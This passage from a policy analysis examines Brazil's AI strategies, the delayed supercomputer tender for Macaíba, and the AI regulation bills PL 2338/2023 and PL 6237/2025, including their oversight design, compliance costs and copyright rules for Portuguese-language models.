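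The planned start at the end of 2027 now looks out of reach. Once FACC republishes the notice, bidders get another 35 working days. If FACC republished it in early December 2026, the bids would open in late January. If the contract were then signed in February 2027 and delivery took 360 days, the machine would reach Macaíba in early 2028. If delivery took the full 520 days, it would arrive in mid-2028, in the plan's final year. Installation and testing could add more time.

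The supplier would receive three payments of about R$320 million each: one on signing, against a guarantee for the full amount; one when FACC accepts the working system; and one a year later. None of these was due because no contract had been signed. Under the draft, the payments also depend on Finep having the money and transferring it.

### Does foreign hardware make Brazil more independent?

Technological sovereignty is one of the main reasons for the purchase, but the most important parts will probably come from abroad. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), the tender's terms of reference, gives the official argument that relying on foreign infrastructure is an economic, scientific and institutional risk that Brazil should reduce.

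In the statement that Ayres quoted, the government responded to concerns about dependence by saying that its strategy was "not to depend on a single company, technology or country", and that the investments would strengthen national control over data. Strickland and Borges (2026), in *Supercomputador fortalece soberania brasileira em IA*, reported that the supercomputer could speed up research, improve public services and help to develop models suited to Brazil. The winning company would also have to train Brazilian staff, work with research institutions and contribute to a national set of AI software.

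Queiroz is not convinced. A bidder earns the points for local production by following the Processo Produtivo Básico, rules that set which manufacturing steps a company must carry out in Brazil. A factory can meet these rules by assembling servers around chips that a foreign company designs and controls. He thinks where the servers are assembled matters less than whether Brazilians can run, maintain and upgrade the system themselves.

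He also found that the tender documents do not clearly require the supplier to use facilities in Brazil before the machine is installed. During that period, the supplier must make at least 5% of the promised computing power and storage available, and the correction to the tender lets it do this remotely, from a commercial cloud or its own facilities.

He is right about the chips. A machine in Macaíba under LNCC's control would protect Brazilian researchers from a foreign cloud company that raised its prices or cut off their access, but not from a foreign government that stopped the sale of spare parts or the next generation of chips. Buying from both American and Chinese companies reduces that danger, since the two governments are unlikely to cut Brazil off at the same time. But Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different software, so researchers cannot simply move their work from one machine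 to the other, and Brazil will have to pay for expertise in both.

But Brazil could not meet the critics' standard with any purchase in 2026, because no Brazilian company makes chips of this kind. The realistic alternative was to keep renting computing power from foreign companies, and owning the machine is better than renting for a country worried about dependence. The complaint about the early-access gap is more practical, and FACC could close that gap by adding a sentence to the revised tender requiring the temporary equipment to be in Brazil.

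## How do the two strategies relate to the AI bill, PL 2338/2023?

EBIA and the PBIA direct public money and programmes, which the executive can do with orders, budgets and loans. It does not need an AI law to buy a supercomputer or train civil servants. The government worked this way before EBIA too. The Senado Federal lists a 2018 decree on digital transformation and a 2020 ministerial order that made AI a priority area.

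PL 2338/2023 would give people rights against the organisations that use AI on them, put duties on companies and public agencies, and punish those that break the rules. Only Congress can create or repeal such duties, whereas a minister could revoke EBIA with another portaria, and a government could end the PBIA by no longer funding it.

### Six years in Congress

PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was the first general AI bill to pass either house of Congress. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in September 2021, five months after EBIA came out. The short bill set out principles and left most of the detail to the agencies that already regulate each sector.

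The Senate wanted a more demanding bill. In 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to write a new draft, and in 2023 he introduced the result as PL 2338. A temporary committee handled the two bills together, according to one of its agendas, the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The Senate passed PL 2338 on 10 December 2024.

The Chamber then set up a special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the revised text. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy group, counted the speakers at the committee's hearings from the second onwards. Companies and business groups made up 33.1%, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 15%. The main topics included the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres and fundamental rights.

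On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Ribeiro's report was still being drafted, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). An agreement matters because if the Chamber amends a Senate bill, the bill returns to the Senate, which can reject the amendments and keep its own text. By mid-July the vote had been delayed until after the October election, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported.

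The Chamber did not vote on the bill before the election. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion there with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), and in early December it was still waiting. That week the Chamber passed a different technology bill, which The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) describes as setting special antitrust rules that could apply to companies such as Meta and Amazon.

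Little time remains in this term. Motta announced a three-week push to clear pending bills before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). The newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027. PL 2338 would carry over to the new term, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills that come from the Senate. However, its special committee would end with the current term, as temporary committees do, so the new Chamber might have to choose a rapporteur again.

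### A separate bill for the oversight system

Since December 2025 there have been two bills to follow. The Senate text creates a national system for regulating AI, known as SIA, led by the data protection agency, ANPD, which had campaigned for the role. In April 2024 the Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, proposed a hybrid system in which existing regulators such as the central bank would keep their own sectors and one authority, chosen by the president, would coordinate them. ANPD (2024) supported the design and argued that the agency was the best candidate for coordinator.

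Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose a law that creates executive bodies or gives them new tasks. The Supreme Court can strike down a law that breaks this rule, even if the president has signed it. The government sent Congress its own bill, PL 6237/2025, to avoid this problem, according to CGI.br (2026), the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that steers the internet in Brazil.

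Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a note for the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces the bill. Its 14 articles would do the following:

- create a Brazilian AI council (CBIA), made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD, as the top body for national AI policy;
- let ANPD issue binding general rules and regulate every activity that has no regulator of its own;
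- leave existing agencies in charge of AI in their sectors, including deciding which new uses count as high-risk;
- set up two advisory committees, one for civil society and business and one for experts.

PL 6237 differs from the Senate text, PL 2338, mainly in the role it gives to a council composed mostly of ministers. The council would approve the strategic guidelines that ANPD and the other regulators carry out, whereas under PL 2338 ANPD leads. The council would also coordinate policies to promote Brazilian AI. This could make promotion and regulation more consistent, but it would also let ministers who want AI projects to succeed guide the agencies that regulate them.

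The council would also overlap with CIT Digital, the committee that supervises the PBIA. The bill mentions neither strategy. It also does not list the ministries that would sit on the council, so even MCTI, which coordinates the PBIA, has no guaranteed seat.

PL 6237 could not replace PL 2338, because it refers throughout to high-risk AI and to penalties but contains no initial list of high-risk uses and no fines. If only PL 6237 passed, Brazil would have regulators with few new rules to enforce. PL 2338 would provide the rules, but without PL 6237 the oversight system could be challenged in court.

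### What the Senate text would mean for projects under the strategies

The bill sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a public benefit, and some software that helps doctors diagnose patients. Most other systems face lighter requirements. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation, or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil.

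The bill could change the rules for the PBIA's diagnosis software for public hospitals, which the health ministry can now run under general health and data protection law. If the software counted as high-risk, its developer would have to document how it works and test it for errors and bias, and the ministry would need staff able to overrule it. The bill would also require an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the software could harm people's rights and how to reduce that harm. Patients could request an explanation and a human review of the result. These steps would take time and money, and the plan's budget does not show their cost separately. They would also provide some of the risk planning that senators could not find when they evaluated the PBIA.

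AI use in the public sector extends beyond hospitals. According to the Câmara dos Deputados, a speaker at a Chamber hearing counted 42 public bodies already using AI, with 117 systems in operation. Eight bodies had issued guidelines. The speaker cited this unevenness as an argument for regulation, and the PBIA would increase the unevenness by funding more systems.

The Senate text sets extra transparency duties for public bodies that use high-risk AI. PL 6237 would have ANPD monitor minimum standards for such systems in the federal administration. ANPD could also question public bodies about their training data, but it could then only recommend changes.

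Both bills also contain measures to help developers, including the regulatory sandbox, a supervised test in which a company can try a new product with some rules relaxed. Under PL 6237, sector regulators would run these tests, ANPD could comment on them, and small companies, startups and research institutions would get priority. Regulators could also reduce or waive some duties. Another article allows federal bodies to encourage AI models suited to Brazil's language and culture but provides no money for this. The PBIA already funds similar work. A startup could therefore get a PBIA loan to build a product and a sandbox place to test it, from two different parts of the state.

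Ribeiro may change some of this. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reports that he called for a "living law" in Lisbon in June 2026. *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (Borges, 2026) reports that on 11 November, still the rapporteur, he argued that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology and that the rules should allow frequent updates. He did not say in those remarks which Senate duties he would drop or soften, and the Senate text remains the only version of PL 2338 that either house has approved. Flexibility could make the rules stricter or looser. PL 6237 already has some, since regulators could add high-risk uses after studying the impact and consulting the public.

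### Would a law hinder the strategies or protect them?

In 2024 the audit court, TCU, studied how the AI bills could hinder EBIA's objectives. EBIA aims to remove barriers to innovation and stimulate Brazilian AI, and compliance is a barrier that weighs most on small companies. If an impact assessment cost R$200,000, it would take 10% of the yearly revenue of a startup with sales of R$2 million, but a negligible share of a multinational's. But EBIA also aims to contribute to ethical principles for AI, which companies can ignore without penalty unless a law enforces them.

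The Senate's 2025 evaluation of EBIA and the PBIA argued instead that the policy needs a law to be stable, because orders and plans can change with each government. The close October election showed that this risk was real.

The argument is sound for regulation but much weaker for funding. PL 2338 would outlast a change of president, so companies and agencies would know what they had to do. But it would not oblige Congress to fund a supercomputer or BNDES to lend to a factory, so a future government could keep the AI law and still abandon the PBIA.

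The burden of regulation is also easier to exaggerate than the harm of having none. A hospital or bank that does not know what the rules will be in two years may delay buying an AI system, and a developer may have to redesign one it has already built. Startupi wrote that the postponed vote left companies in a regulatory vacuum. The PBIA depends on companies deciding to borrow, so a moderately strict law now may do it less harm than several more years of waiting.

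Ribeiro's work in the Chamber illustrates how closely the two aims are tied. In February 2026 Motta also made him rapporteur of the bill for Redata, a tax regime meant to attract data centres, according to *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Lourenço, 2026). The original estimate was that Redata would reduce tax revenue by R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028, about 70 times what the PBIA sets aside for regulation and governance over five years.

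Critics see a conflict of interest. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused the deputy of helping technology companies get tax breaks while stripping AI regulation of its substance, and suspected that an industry's interests were behind it. Lourenço pointed to the tax bill, the deputy's support for looser rules and a publicly funded trip on which he visited Google, Meta and Microsoft. This evidence is circumstantial, because a deputy who believed that Brazil needs investment more than strict rules could have done all of these things. The deputy's written report will be better evidence. In November he also warned about companies losing control of their systems and said that people cannot hand their responsibilities to a machine.

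### The regulation axis as preparation for the law

The PBIA's fifth axis is the part of the plan closest to the bill. It has only R$103 million, and its projects produce guidance and research but cannot enforce rules. Several projects do, however, match functions that PL 6237 would create.

| PBIA project | Related task in PL 6237 |
|---|---|
| Guides to responsible AI | ANPD must publish guides that make it easier to comply |
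| Brazilian AI observatory | The new council must promote statistics and studies on AI in Brazil |
| Algorithmic transparency centre | ANPD would accredit institutions to see data for audits and research |
| Networks of experts | A committee of experts and scientists would advise the system |

The observatory is the most advanced example, and already collects indicators on how Brazilians develop and use AI. NIC.br, which carries out CGI.br's decisions, runs it. CGI.br argues that this experience qualifies it for a seat on the advisory committee for civil society and business. CGI.br is lobbying for itself, but a regulator would need this kind of data to decide which uses are high-risk.

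The case for starting early is that few people know how to audit AI. To check whether a hiring system discriminates, an auditor needs access to the system, suitable test data and a method that can withstand the company's objections. If a university centre spent two or three years developing such methods before the law took effect, ANPD could call on trained people from the start. The work would be useful even if Congress never passed the bill, since public bodies already run AI systems and many could use the guidance.

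However, the transparency centre was still only a plan in August 2026. Guides written before the law may need rewriting once Congress settles the duties, and voluntary guidance can become an excuse for delay. Research also cannot replace the staff at ANPD or a sector regulator who must open cases, demand documents and defend fines in court. The axis is a reasonable start on building the knowledge that enforcement needs, but it does not fund enforcement.

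### Who pays for the text in a Portuguese-language model?

The bill could raise the PBIA's costs most directly through copyright, by making the Portuguese-language models the plan funds more expensive. Developers train such models on huge amounts of text, and newspapers, publishers and authors own the rights to much of the best modern Portuguese writing.

The bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). Under the Senate text, developers would also have to disclose which protected works they used, and rights holders could refuse permission. There is an exception for research bodies, schools, museums, archives and libraries that have lawful access to the works and no commercial purpose.

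So the effect depends on who builds the model and why. A company that used a PBIA loan to build a commercial chatbot would have to pay, while a university that trained a model purely for research would not. It is harder to say what should happen when a public university trains a model with a federal grant and companies then build paid services on it. The PBIA is meant to produce models that businesses and public services will use, so this case could be common. A clear rule for it would help the plan more than a general promise to support innovation.

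Opponents of the rule argue that it would leave Brazil further behind. Brazilian developers must follow Brazilian law, while a foreign company may have trained its model abroad years ago, and Brazilian authorities would struggle to check what it used. The rule could therefore put the greatest burden on the local projects that the government is funding. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed removing copyright from the bill because he thought it too complex for a general AI law, according to the Senado Federal's report on the amendments, but the Senate kept it.

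Supporters answer that writers and news organisations should not have to subsidise the AI industry, least of all when the resulting systems compete with them for readers. Another, more practical argument is that a model for Brazil needs a steady supply of new Brazilian writing, which will shrink if writers cannot earn a living. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reported that specialists and government representatives at a Senate debate in August 2026 wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation. That aim leaves open how much developers should pay.

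How much developers must pay for copyrighted material matters more than the principle that they must pay. If licences for the PBIA's models cost R$100 million, they would take 9% of the planned R$1.1 billion, or 20% of the R$500 million that the FNDCT had earmarked in grants by April 2025. That would be a serious cost, but the plan could still go ahead. Developers could reduce the cost by using material that copyright does not cover, such as laws, court decisions and older books. The government could also negotiate one set of licences for all the models it funds, so that small developers would not have to bargain with each publisher.
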